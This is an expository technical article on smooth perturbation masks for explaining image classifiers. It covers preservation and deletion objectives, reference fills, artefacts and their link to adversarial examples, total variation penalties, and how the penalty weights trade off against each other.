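# Smooth masks for explaining image classifiers: construction, tests and limits

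## What a perturbation mask is and what it shows

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one number for each category in a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "mousetrap". Current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the mapping from large collections of labelled pictures. Each number is a class score (or logit), and the highest score decides the label. Class scores have no fixed scale, so networks usually end with the softmax function, which turns the scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

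p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

People read p_c as the probability of class c. Editing the picture can affect the score and the probability differently. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, covering the cat may leave the dog score unchanged but raise the dog probability, because the cat's term in the denominator shrinks. An explanation of the probability can therefore highlight evidence for rival classes as well as for the class in question. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) explained the softmax probability, while *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) explained the class score.

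Attribution means finding which parts of an input are responsible for a particular output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as dividing the credit for a prediction among the input's features, which for a picture are its pixels. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give a typical reason for doing this. If snow appears only in the training pictures of polar bears, a classifier can label every bear correctly by detecting snow. A map of the pixels behind the decision might reveal this shortcut, which the classifier's accuracy would not.

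One family of attribution methods sends a gradient back through the network to find how fast the class score changes when each pixel value changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented the result as a heat map, usually called a saliency map. The other family edits the picture, runs the classifier again and records how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by covering portions of the picture. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes these methods as input-output experiments and rates them closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients, because a rate of change does not measure what a region contributes by being there. Fong and Vedaldi's counterexample is a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, whose gradient is w for every picture, even a blank one. Trędowicz,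 Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, add that a pixel can have a large gradient while other pixels carry the same information, so removing it might lower the score only slightly.

Mask methods belong to the editing family, though most of them also use gradients to improve the mask step by step. Fong and Vedaldi use 300 steps. The result is a claim that anyone can check by feeding the edited picture to the classifier.

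### The mask and the edited picture

A perturbation mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. A classifier needs a full grid of numbers, so removing a pixel always means putting something else in its place. That something is the reference content r. The edited picture e is then a weighted average, taken pixel by pixel, which Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, write as

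e = m·x + (1 − m)·r

If a pixel has brightness 200 in the original x and 120 in the reference content, a mask value of 0.25 gives the edited pixel brightness 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140. Masks have fractional values mainly to make the search easier. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 masks made only of zeros and ones, far too many to try, but a search that allows intermediate values can improve the mask in small steps along a gradient.

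Fong and Vedaldi used three kinds of reference content, and they remain the usual ones. A constant fill puts one colour, typically the average, wherever the mask is 0. A noise fill draws a random value for each pixel. A blur fill takes a heavily blurred copy of the same picture, so that the coarse layout survives and the detail goes. Blur also permits a variant that the formula above does not cover: Fong and colleagues set the width of the blur at each pixel to σ_max·(1 − m), so that a half-removed pixel looks moderately blurred instead of like a double exposure of a sharp and a blurred photograph. (The 2017 paper prints the width as σ₀·m, which would blur the pixels that the mask keeps. The 2019 formula has the direction right.)

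None of these fills is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green fill may count as evidence for grass, and so raise the score of animals that often stand on it. Blur removes little of the evidence in a picture of a seashore or a mountain range, because most of that evidence is coarse. Wagner and colleagues chose the average colour partly because it made the network's prediction more uncertain than blur did. Trędowicz and colleagues mix the blurred copy with a warped, flipped and recoloured copy of the same picture, so that a mask cannot succeed by relying on the texture and colour that blurring leaves behind.

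The choice of reference can change the explanation even when the classifier stays the same. Sarpong and Commey show this with a two-feature model, f = x₁·x₂, at the input (1, 1). They divide the credit using Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input. With the reference (0, 0), each feature receives half the credit. With the reference (1, 0), the second feature receives all of it, because the first has the same value in the reference and the input. Both results are correct because they describe different comparisons. A mask likewise means little unless its author states the reference content.

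### The preservation game and the deletion game

Given a mask and a fill, two searches suggest themselves. The preservation game looks for a small region that keeps the class score high when everything else is gone. The deletion game looks for a small region whose removal makes the score fall. Write f_c(m) for the classifier's output for class c on the edited picture, and Σ for a sum over all pixels. Fong and Vedaldi pose the games as two minimisation problems:

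preservation: minimise λ·Σ m − f_c(m)

deletion: minimise λ·Σ (1 − m) + f_c(m)

The number λ is the penalty for each pixel kept or removed. In the preservation game, keeping one more pixel improves the objective only if it raises the output by more than λ, and in the deletion game, removing one more improves it only if the output falls by more than λ. Many papers invert the deletion mask before showing it, so that bright areas mark the important region in both games.

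The preservation game looks for sufficient evidence, a region that gives the class a high score on its own, while the deletion game looks for necessary evidence, a region without which the score falls. A four-pixel image can illustrate the difference. Suppose pixels A and B each show the face of a seal, C and D show water, and the fill contributes nothing to the score. The seal score is 9 whenever A is visible, 8 when B is visible without A, and 0 when neither is visible. Let λ be 1.

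| Region | Score with only the region visible | Preservation cost | Score with the region removed | Deletion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A | 9 | 1 − 9 = −8 | 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| B | 8 | 1 − 8 = −7 | 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| A and B | 9 | 2 − 9 = −7 | 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| All four | 9 | 4 − 9 = −5 | 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

Keeping A alone gives the lowest preservation cost, and deleting A and B together gives the lowest deletion cost. Adding C or D to any region raises both costs by 1 and changes no score. Someone who saw only the preservation mask would conclude that B plays no part, although B alone would have been enough to produce the same decision.

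If the score is instead 9 only when A and B are both visible, and 0 otherwise, preservation has to keep both pixels, while deletion needs to remove only one, and either will do. The deletion region is therefore larger than the preservation region when the evidence is redundant, and smaller when the evidence works only in combination.

This probably explains why researchers disagree about which game gives smaller masks. In a photograph of seals, Dabkowski and Gal found that a tiny region showing part of one whiskered face kept the classifier over 90% confident, while the region that had to be removed to destroy the prediction was much larger. Wagner and colleagues, who optimise every pixel separately, report that deletion generally gives the sparser masks. Fine patterns may well depend on many pixels at once, in which case changing a few is enough to spoil them.

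The difference between the two games matters in medicine. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) applied both to a network that detects bleeding in brain CT scans. In the scans shown, the sufficient mask marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary mask covered at least part of every one. A doctor who took the sufficient mask for a map of the bleeding would miss some of it. The experiment also shows why the choice of fill matters. After the necessary region was removed, the output settled near 0.64, far from zero, because that is the network's output for the average scan used as the fill.

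The winning regions share a pixel in both versions of the four-pixel example, which illustrates a general result. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proves that every sufficient set overlaps every necessary set if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the picture never changes the label. If the two sets shared no pixels, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient one visible, so the label would stay the same and the removed set would not be necessary after all. Real networks violate this assumption. In one of the paper's pictures, ResNet50, a widely used network from 2015, returned "ladybug" from a small set of pixels, but revealing at most 20 more changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

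Calling a region "sufficient" also requires a threshold. Kelly and Chockler's minimal sets average about 4% of the picture, but they only have to preserve the label. ResNet50 recognised one washbasin with confidence 0.6, and the minimal set kept that label with a confidence of 0.04. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) requires the region to keep over 90% of the original score when the rest of the picture is blurred.

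The hybrid that Fong and colleagues describe combines both games in one mask. It maximises f_c(m) − f_c(1 − m), so the score must stay high when the region is kept and fall when it is removed. In the seal example, A and B together give a value of 9 − 0 = 9 and A alone gives 9 − 8 = 1, so the hybrid selects both faces and no longer shows that one would have been enough.

### Faithfulness and legibility

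A mask can be unfaithful or illegible, and these two failures are unrelated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the classifier responds to. Legibility is how easily a person can understand the explanation. For a mask, legibility mostly means having a few connected regions with clear positions. A mask of fine speckle over the whole picture could be perfectly faithful but too hard to read to be useful.

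Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a related distinction for language models between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The warning applies to images too. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, a study by Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), 65 participants rated one type of saliency map as more sufficient and trustworthy. Their ratings measured perception, so the study had to use a separate numerical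 test for faithfulness.

A mask can be easy to read and still highlight an implausible region. Fong and Vedaldi's mask for a picture labelled "chocolate sauce" picked out the spoon and not the jar of sauce. Because this looked like a mistake, they perturbed each object by hand and found that perturbing the spoon lowered the score more. The training pictures for the class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also notes that how well a map fits the object doesn't show whether the map is faithful, because the classifier may rely on the surroundings.

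Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the question it answers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires an explanation to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. The preservation mask in the seal example fails that standard because it leaves out B, but it correctly answers "what would have been enough?" Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) complain in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has never agreed on what saliency maps are for. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this problem by treating an explanation as a rule that predicts the classifier's output on edited pictures, and they measure faithfulness by how often the rule is right. Common numerical tests, such as the deletion and insertion scores, track the output as pixels are removed or restored in order of rank.

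### What a smoothness prior is

Neither game requires neighbouring pixels to have similar mask values, so a search that can set every pixel freely often returns scattered patterns. Some of these are explanation artefacts, which change the score by creating misleading structure. A smoothness prior is any restriction or penalty that makes the mask vary slowly or regularly across the picture. In statistics, a prior is an assumption made before looking at the data, and here the assumption is that the evidence comes in patches. A row of mask values 1, 0, 1, 0 keeps as many pixels as 1, 1, 0, 0, so the λ penalty is the same for both, but a smoothness prior favours the second row because it has only one boundary.

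The prior can enter as a penalty, such as total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. It can also limit which masks the search may consider, which is the approach Fong and colleagues take. Either way it serves both aims of the previous section, and people do not always say which they have in mind. Fong and Vedaldi wanted regular masks chiefly to keep artefacts out. *SSplain* (2025), a method for photographs of the retina, imposes smoothness so that the marked pieces of blood vessel join up, largely for legibility. The prior constrains the mask, not the network, so a smooth mask will show a patch even if the classifier responds to scattered fine texture.

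Several other techniques smooth something other than the mask. Blurring the picture is one way to make the reference content that replaces masked pixels. Both smooth and jagged masks can use either a blurred fill or flat grey. *SmoothGrad* (2017) smooths the gradient by adding noise to many copies of the picture, computing a gradient map for each and averaging the maps. The noise serves only to steady the gradient, and the method has no region to keep or remove.

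Smoothing the model goes furthest, because it changes the model being explained. Bhusal and colleagues put a blurring filter inside the network and trained it on pictures altered to provoke errors. Its gradient maps were sparser than those of an ordinary network and changed less when the picture changed slightly. On ImageNette, a small subset of the ImageNet photo collection, accuracy on unaltered pictures was 96.3% for the ordinary network, 70.8% after training on altered pictures, and 66.6% with the filter added as well. The cleaner maps describe the network with the filter, so they are not evidence of how the ordinary network makes its decisions.

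## Why an unrestricted mask finds artefacts

Dabkowski and Gal took a photograph that a classifier confidently labelled "tabby cat" and produced a mask that destroyed the prediction. Nothing forced the mask to be smooth, and it changed the picture by tiny amounts, in a fine pattern that people can barely see. The mask is worthless as an explanation because it leaves the whole cat in plain view.

The size penalty does little to prevent this, because moving every pixel 5% of the way towards the fill increases it by the same amount as deleting 5% of the pixels completely.

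### The resemblance to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A common recipe computes how sensitive the output is to each pixel and then nudges every pixel in the harmful direction. Wagner and colleagues point out that a mask search performs a very similar computation. If g_i is the gradient of the class output with respect to pixel i of the edited picture, the chain rule gives

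∂f_c/∂m_i = g_i·(x_i − r_i)

(For a colour picture, the right-hand side is a sum over the three colour channels.) The search therefore uses the same sensitivities as an attacker would, each multiplied by the difference between the picture and the fill.

An attacker can add any pattern within a size limit, whereas a mask can only blend the picture with the fill. A pixel with brightness 200 and a fill of 120 can end up anywhere between those values, but it cannot become brighter than 200, even if brightening it would fool the network. If the mask has one value per pixel, it also has to blend red, green and blue in the same proportion. Where the fill matches the picture, the mask has no effect. However, a mask can change a pixel by much more than a typical attack does. Fong and Vedaldi limited their adversarial examples to changes of 8 brightness levels, while a mask can change the pixel in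 this example by up to 80.

The two searches are similar enough that a mask can sometimes undo an adversarial change. Fong and Vedaldi ran the deletion game on 5,000 adversarial pictures and applied the resulting masks. This restored the label the network had given the clean picture in about 41% of cases. The masks also looked abnormal enough that a second network, trained to tell clean pictures from adversarial ones by their masks alone, was right 93.6% of the time.

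Adversarial patterns can cancel features in the picture or add features of another class, according to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023). The deletion game requires only cancelling features, but an unrestricted mask can also add them. Without their safeguard, Wagner and colleagues could even produce the class "limousine" from a photograph of a lizard. They consider the risk greatest when the search starts from the fill alone and adds parts of the picture, because every step then creates new structure.

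### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

Fong and Vedaldi published two masks of this kind in 2017, both for GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. One, for a photograph of a cup, had structured swirls along the rim, which stopped the network from recognising the picture. The other, for a photograph of a pole against the sky, had sharp, unnatural marks in the sky and left the pole intact, even though deleting the pole would have been the obvious way to lower the score.

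The sky mask used a constant fill, and Fong and Vedaldi report that constant and noise fills produce artefacts more easily than blur. Suppose every pixel in a row of sky has brightness 200 and the constant fill is 120. The mask 1, 0, 1, 0 turns the row into 200, 120, 200, 120, which adds hard stripes to the photograph. The hallucination score, a later measure, counts added edges of this sort. A blurred copy of an even sky still has brightness 200, so the same mask changes nothing when the fill is blur. A noise fill gives each pixel a random value, and some of those values happen to push the score in the right direction. The mask can use the noise at those pixels and keep the original picture elsewhere. This only works reliably while the noise stays the same, which is one reason why Dabkowski and Gal draw a new random fill each time they apply a mask.

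The printed settings support this account. The sky mask had the same size and smoothness penalties as the paper's standard masks, which used blur. The change of fill probably explains the different result, although the search also targeted the network's top five classes instead of one. The cup mask suggests that blur may not be enough to prevent artefacts, because that search applied all three fills jointly and still found the swirls, with a smoothness penalty one tenth of the standard one.

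Blur gives less protection than the sky example suggests. Near a contour the blurred copy differs from the original, so a mask can still build patterns there. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a trade-off in blur strength, where a slight blur adds almost no artefacts but barely removes anything, and a very strong one turns the picture into a nearly constant colour. Blur can also introduce coarse artefacts. Trędowicz and colleagues shift, rotate and recolour the edited picture at every step, partly to stop their masks from exploiting these.

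### How much noise a search can select

Artefacts don't have to involve an elaborate pattern. When a search picks the best of many candidates, that candidate's score is partly due to chance, and how much depends on the number of separate choices the search can make. The following calculation is the author's own illustration, not a measurement of any network.

Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, and keeping each pixel adds a random amount to the class score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. No pixel carries real evidence, so a region chosen in advance adds nothing to the score on average.

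Now let the search keep the best 5%, about 2,509 pixels. The top 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and its average is about 2.06 standard deviations above. The gain is

2,509 × 2.06s ≈ 5,170s

Next, make the search keep or remove whole blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. There are 28 × 28 = 784 blocks. Each block adds up 64 independent amounts, many of which cancel, so its total has a standard deviation of √64·s = 8s and not 64s. The best 5% is about 39.2 blocks, and the gain is

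39.2 × 2.06 × 8s ≈ 645s

Both searches keep the same area, but the second collects an eighth as much noise. In general, blocks of side b reduce the gain by a factor of b, so 16 by 16 blocks would lower it to about 323s.

The block search has a drawback when some of the evidence is real. Suppose one pixel adds exactly 5s. The pixel search always selects it, because 5s is far above the cut-off of 1.645s. The block search selects a block only if its total exceeds 1.645 × 8s ≈ 13.2s, and the other 63 pixels contribute noise with a standard deviation of about 7.9s. The block containing the important pixel exceeds the cut-off only about 15% of the time, and when it does, the mask marks 64 pixels instead of one.

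The block search does better when the evidence is spread over a patch. If every pixel in a block adds an average of 0.5s on top of the noise, the pixel search selects each pixel only about 13% of the time, while the block search selects the whole block about 99% of the time. Smoothness limits how much noise a search can select, but it also prevents the search from isolating real detail smaller than a block.

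This result depends largely on independence, which means that the pixels' contributions add up and that one pixel's contribution doesn't help predict its neighbour's. If all 64 pixels in a block always had the same value, the block total would have a standard deviation of 64s, the gain would return to 5,170s, and smoothing would achieve nothing. Real networks presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, since they respond to neighbouring pixels together.

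Coarse masks can create artefacts. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". The network was responding to the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions had little to do with what remained visible. Blurring the patches instead reduced this missingness bias but did not remove it.

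Jain and colleagues also ran Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game on a 14 by 14 grid, with a total variation penalty and a black fill. They then blacked out the highest-ranked patches and counted how often the label changed. The learned masks did no better than a random ranking. The masks may still have been right, because the black squares used in the test change the label whichever patches they cover. It can therefore be impossible to verify a smooth mask learned with a black fill by blacking out the patches it ranks highest.

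### Whether artefacts are informative

One can object that an artefact shows how the network really behaves. If a faint pattern stops the network from recognising a cat, a method that hides this sensitivity makes the network look more robust than it is.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, removed pixels step by step, trying to keep the network's confidence high, and filled the gaps with the average colour. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence. The remaining pixels looked like scattered dots. People who saw 5% of the pixels named the right class 19% of the time, while the networks were slightly more confident on those pixels than on the full pictures. On ImageNet, a network still classified a picture as "pizza" from the outline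 of the plate and the table behind it.

Carter and colleagues then trained new networks only on these 5% subsets. The new networks reached 95.0% accuracy on subsets of unseen pictures, against 95.2% for networks of the same design trained and tested on full pictures. With randomly chosen pixels, accuracy was 51%. They conclude that the dots are valid statistical signals in the data. A faithful method should therefore show them, and a method that favours what people expect to see may mislead its users.

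The retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network with access to the whole picture chose which pixels to keep. The positions of the dots may therefore reveal the class, and the experiment cannot separate that from information in the pixels. The subsets were also specific to the network that chose them. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them.

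Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts are informative, since they explain part of the network's behaviour. But they want to describe the network "under normal operating conditions", where pictures with such patterns almost never occur. Because they treat an explanation as a prediction, they also expect it to hold when the edit changes a little. They checked this by blurring their learned masks, thresholding them to zeros and ones, and applying them to 5,000 pictures with each of the three fills. The scores fell quickly in every case, which would be very unlikely if each mask relied on one delicate pattern.

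The reply works well against the marks in the sky, which were not in the photograph and so cannot be why the network gave it its original label. It works less well against the pizza, because the plate and the table were in the original and the network may well use them on ordinary pictures. Carter and colleagues stress that their subsets consist of unmodified pixels, although an isolated pixel on a flat fill has edges that the original lacked. A smoothness prior suppresses scattered dots whether they are real evidence or new structure, and the smooth mask alone doesn't show which it has suppressed. Anyone auditing a dataset for shortcuts or testing a network's security therefore has good reason to look at the jagged mask too.

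### Adversarially trained networks and transformers

If artefacts come from the same sensitivities as adversarial examples, a network that resists adversarial examples should produce fewer artefacts. Adversarial training, the standard way to build this resistance, trains a network on altered pictures. In older studies, however, Carter and colleagues found the same kind of meaningless subsets in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and Jain and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had missingness bias similar to that of the ordinary one.

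The nearest recent evidence concerns gradient maps. Bhusal and colleagues obtained sparser maps through adversarial training, not through the blurring filter. On CIFAR-10, the training alone raised a concentration index from 0.49 to 0.68 on a scale of 0 to 1. But it also made the maps change more relative to the network's output, so an explanation could shift while the prediction stayed almost the same. Since a mask search follows gradients, steadier gradients might produce fewer artefacts. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this by optimising free masks on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network.

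A vision transformer lets a researcher leave out parts of a picture instead of painting over them. It cuts the picture into patches, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and can process any number of tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) argues that leaving tokens out avoids missingness bias altogether. Jain and colleagues found that a small transformer usually gave the same label, or a related one, after losing large parts of the picture.

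Mask optimisation cannot easily use missing tokens, because a token is either present or absent and a gradient search needs values in between. It therefore has to blend pixels with a fill. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, a transformer with blacked-out pixels showed much less bias than ResNet-50, but more than a transformer with missing tokens. The remaining bias can be serious. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. They reduced the bias by adding one linear layer that adjusts the class scores, trained so that the answer on a masked picture matches the answer on the full one. An explanation of the adjusted scores then describes the network together with the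 added layer.

Transformers also differ considerably from one another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measured the instability of Grad-CAM++, a method that builds heat maps from a network's internal activations. The score averaged 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on one transformer, but a different transformer design did not have this problem. A few images with extreme scores account for much of the high average.

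Trędowicz and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They optimise a separate mask value for every pixel on recent transformers, with no smoothness penalty, and their masks are compact and coherent. They get similar results on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so their random shifts and mixed fills probably explain the results more than the transformer does.

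## Smoothing by penalties and low resolution

To keep out artefacts like the swirls on the cup, Fong and Vedaldi make the mask too coarse to draw them. They keep the deletion game but search over a grid of only 28 by 28 mask values, charge for differences between neighbouring values, and shift the picture slightly under the mask while the search runs. The full objective is

minimise λ₁·Σ (1 − m) + λ₂·Σ |∇m|^β + E_τ[f_c(e_τ)]

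The first term is the size penalty of the deletion game. The second is the total variation penalty, which adds up the β-th powers of ∇m, the horizontal and vertical differences between neighbouring mask values. Both penalties are sums over the 784 cells of the grid, not the pixels of the picture. The third term is the class probability on the edited picture e_τ, averaged (E) over small random shifts τ.

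With the standard settings, the search runs as follows:

1. Try discs of growing radius at the centre of the picture, and take the smallest one whose removal lowers the probability by 99% of what blurring the whole picture would achieve. Soften its edge and shrink it to 28 by 28 cells. This is the starting mask.
2. Enlarge the mask eight times, to 224 by 224, and blur it with a Gaussian kernel (a bell-shaped weighting) 5 pixels wide.
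3. Shift it against the picture by a random whole number of pixels from 0 to 3.
4. Blur the picture where the mask removes it, with a kernel up to 10 pixels wide, and read off GoogLeNet's probability for the class.
5. Compute the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the 784 values and change them by one step of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat 300 times. The published weights are λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ = 10⁻², with β = 3.

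The search starts from a disc that already destroys the prediction, so it mostly has to shrink and reshape that region. Fong and Vedaldi, in their *Supplementary Materials*, report that random and uniform starting masks worked less well, and that they soften the disc because a hard rim could itself trigger artefacts. The coarse grid cuts the number of free mask values from 50,176 to 784. The random shift works against patterns that must align with the picture to the pixel, since a pattern that lowers the score at one step will be slightly out of place at the next. Three pixels is less than half a grid cell, so a mask over a dog's face still covers the face. Using blur as the reference content avoids the hard contrasts that a constant or noise fill creates.

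Fong and Vedaldi did not report results with each of these parts removed. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, reported them for I-GOS, a later method that minimises a similar objective but steps in a different direction. Dropping the total variation term lowered the insertion score by 29% when the mask had one value per pixel, but by only 9% on a 28 by 28 grid, so low resolution alone seems to provide much of the benefit of smoothing. The deletion score barely changed in either case, as expected if the masks found without the term were artefacts that still destroy the prediction but mark pixels that don't support it.

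### The exponent in the total variation penalty

Suppose a row of mask values rises from 0 to 1 in k equal steps. Each step is 1/k, so the row costs

k·(1/k)^β = k^(1−β)

| Steps in the rise | Cost with β = 1 | Cost with β = 2 | Cost with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sharp edge) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With β = 1, a sharp edge receives the same penalty as a ramp of any length. With β = 3, a five-step ramp receives 1/25 of the penalty for a sharp edge. Astronomers face the same choice of exponent when they reconstruct pictures from telescope data. According to *Image reconstruction with the JWST Interferometer* (2025), an exponent of 1 preserves edges between flat plateaus but makes the picture look cartoonish if the penalty is too strong, while an exponent of 2 smooths the picture into gentle slopes. The paper also notes that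 with β = 1, gradient methods can become unstable at zero, where the absolute value has a kink.

For a mask made only of zeros and ones, the penalty equals the length of the region's boundary whatever the exponent β, so it always favours a few compact patches over scattered dots. The exponent matters once the mask can take values in between. With β = 1, softening the boundary does not reduce the penalty, so the other terms determine how sharp the boundary is. With β = 3, softening removes almost all of the penalty, and the mask becomes a mound with no definite edge, from which a region can be extracted only by choosing a threshold.

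The larger exponent comes from attempts to reconstruct a picture from a network's internal activations. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), an exponent of 1 left isolated spikes in the reconstructions, and an exponent of 2 removed them but blurred the edges. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) explains that with an exponent of 1, the penalty between two points depends only on the total change. In two dimensions, the penalty is therefore smallest when the change is concentrated along a very short boundary, which produces a dot. In a mask, such a dot would remove an isolated speck of the picture.

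The published weights imply a wide ramp at the mask's edge. Take a straight boundary around a fully removed region and let the mask return to 1 over k cells. For each cell of boundary length, the ramp adds 0.01/k² to the objective through total variation, plus 0.0001 for each of the extra (k − 1)/2 cells' worth of picture it removes. The sum is 0.01 for a sharp edge and reaches its minimum, about 0.0005, at k = 7, which is 56 pixels, or a quarter of the picture's width. This calculation ignores corners and the classifier's own term, but its direction agrees with what Fong and Vedaldi saw. They changed β to 2 and λ₁ to 10⁻³ when they wanted sharper masks, and the same calculation gives a ramp of four or five cells for these values.

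A high exponent hardly discourages faint, fine patterns, because raising a small difference to the third power makes it negligible. A full-contrast checkerboard on the 28 by 28 grid has 1,512 neighbouring pairs that differ by 1, so its penalty is 15.12, far more than any mask could gain by lowering a probability. If the values alternate between 1 and 0.95 instead, the penalty is 15.12 × 0.05³, or about 0.002. With β = 1 it would be 0.76. Faint, fine patterns were what defeated the "tabby cat" classifier. In this method, the enlargement and blur of step 2 suppress them, reducing the contrast of such a checkerboard to less than 4% of its original value. Keeping the exponent of 3 but giving every pixel its own mask value, with no blur, removes this protection.

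### Evidence that the masks find the right region

In Fong and Vedaldi's test on 5,000 pictures, the blurred and thresholded masks still suppressed the score under all three fills, although the search had used only blur. Masks thresholded between 0.2 and 0.6 tended to cover the part of the object that the learned mask had marked. The test is weaker evidence that this region is the best one, because a higher threshold also removes more of the picture, and the probability must eventually fall wherever the region lies.

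Fong and Vedaldi compared their learned masks with heat maps from other methods. For each mask or heat map, they drew the tightest box around everything above a threshold, blurred the picture inside the box and measured the remaining class probability. They repeated this for a range of thresholds and recorded the smallest box that reduced the probability by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. The learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. In one photograph of a truck, another method's heat map highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the truck probability from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply.

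The box test favours smooth masks. A scattered mask with one stray dot in a corner gets a very large box even if every other dot is in the right place. The learned masks were also fitted to blurred pictures for the same network, while the competing heat maps were not. A box captures only the extent of a mask, not its shape, so the test supports the location of a smooth mask more than its outline.

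The mask's outline matters when people draw finer conclusions from it. Fong and Vedaldi compared mask values around the eyes and feet of animals in 3,558 pictures from 76 classes, and found the eyes more important on average in every class. The feet kept 3.82 times as much of their mask value as the eyes in tigers, but only 1.07 times as much in bison. But the mask's ramps are dozens of pixels wide, so a mask centred anywhere on a face will also mark the eyes. The comparison therefore shows that heads matter more than feet, but not that the eyes in particular do.

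Smoothing causes the most trouble for small objects. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that their method did not produce clear heat maps for very small objects, and they attribute this to the size and total variation penalties, which work well for objects that are easy to see. Low resolution also contributes. If the search removes a single grid cell completely and leaves its neighbours alone, the blur of step 2 spreads the removal out, and only about 30% of it remains at the cell's centre. The search has to remove a block of roughly three by three cells, or 24 by 24 pixels, to remove the middle almost entirely. The mask therefore cannot remove an object 8 pixels across without also removing its surroundings, so it cannot show which of the two the network's output depended on. However, the supplement reports surprisingly good masks for some tiny traffic lights.

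Some failures have other causes. For a passenger car and a priest's vestment, the mask covered only a small part of the object, which may be a correct answer to the deletion game but looks incomplete. In a photograph where even people struggle to see the holster, the search became unstable for several networks. Preservation masks also looked worse than deletion masks. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to there always being some evidence to delete, whereas raising an already low score may require creating artefacts.

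### Score, area and roughness in different units

The objective adds a probability, a number of cells and a sum of cubed differences. Fong and colleagues point out that these quantities "are not commensurate", so different weights give different masks and the method provides no criterion for choosing between them. With λ₁ = 10⁻⁴, removing a cell adds as much to the objective as a 0.0001 increase in the probability.

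Suppose one mask removes 60 cells and leaves a probability of 0.10, while another, equally rough, removes 300 cells and leaves 0.02. At λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ their losses are 0.106 and 0.050, so the large mask has the lower loss. At λ₁ = 10⁻³ the losses are 0.16 and 0.32, so the small mask does. Fong and Vedaldi used both values in the same paper, 10⁻⁴ by default and 10⁻³ for locating objects. Neither mask is wrong, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell how much of its size comes from the network and how much from λ₁.

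The penalty weights also have to change with the resolution of the grid. If the grid shrinks from 28 to 14 cells a side, the same patch covers a quarter as many cells, so λ₁ has to be four times larger to keep the patch's penalty the same. A slope of fixed width on the picture now has half as many steps, each twice as steep. With β = 3, the penalty for each step is eight times larger, but there are half as many steps along the slope and half as many rows across it, so the total doubles and λ₂ has to halve. Fong and Vedaldi arrived at the same rule by trial when they placed masks on a network's internal layers. Going from a 27 by 27 layer to a 6 by 6 layer, they raised λ₁ a hundredfold and cut λ₂ to a tenth. The scaling argument alone would give factors of about 20 and 4.5, so these weights must also reflect other differences between the layers.

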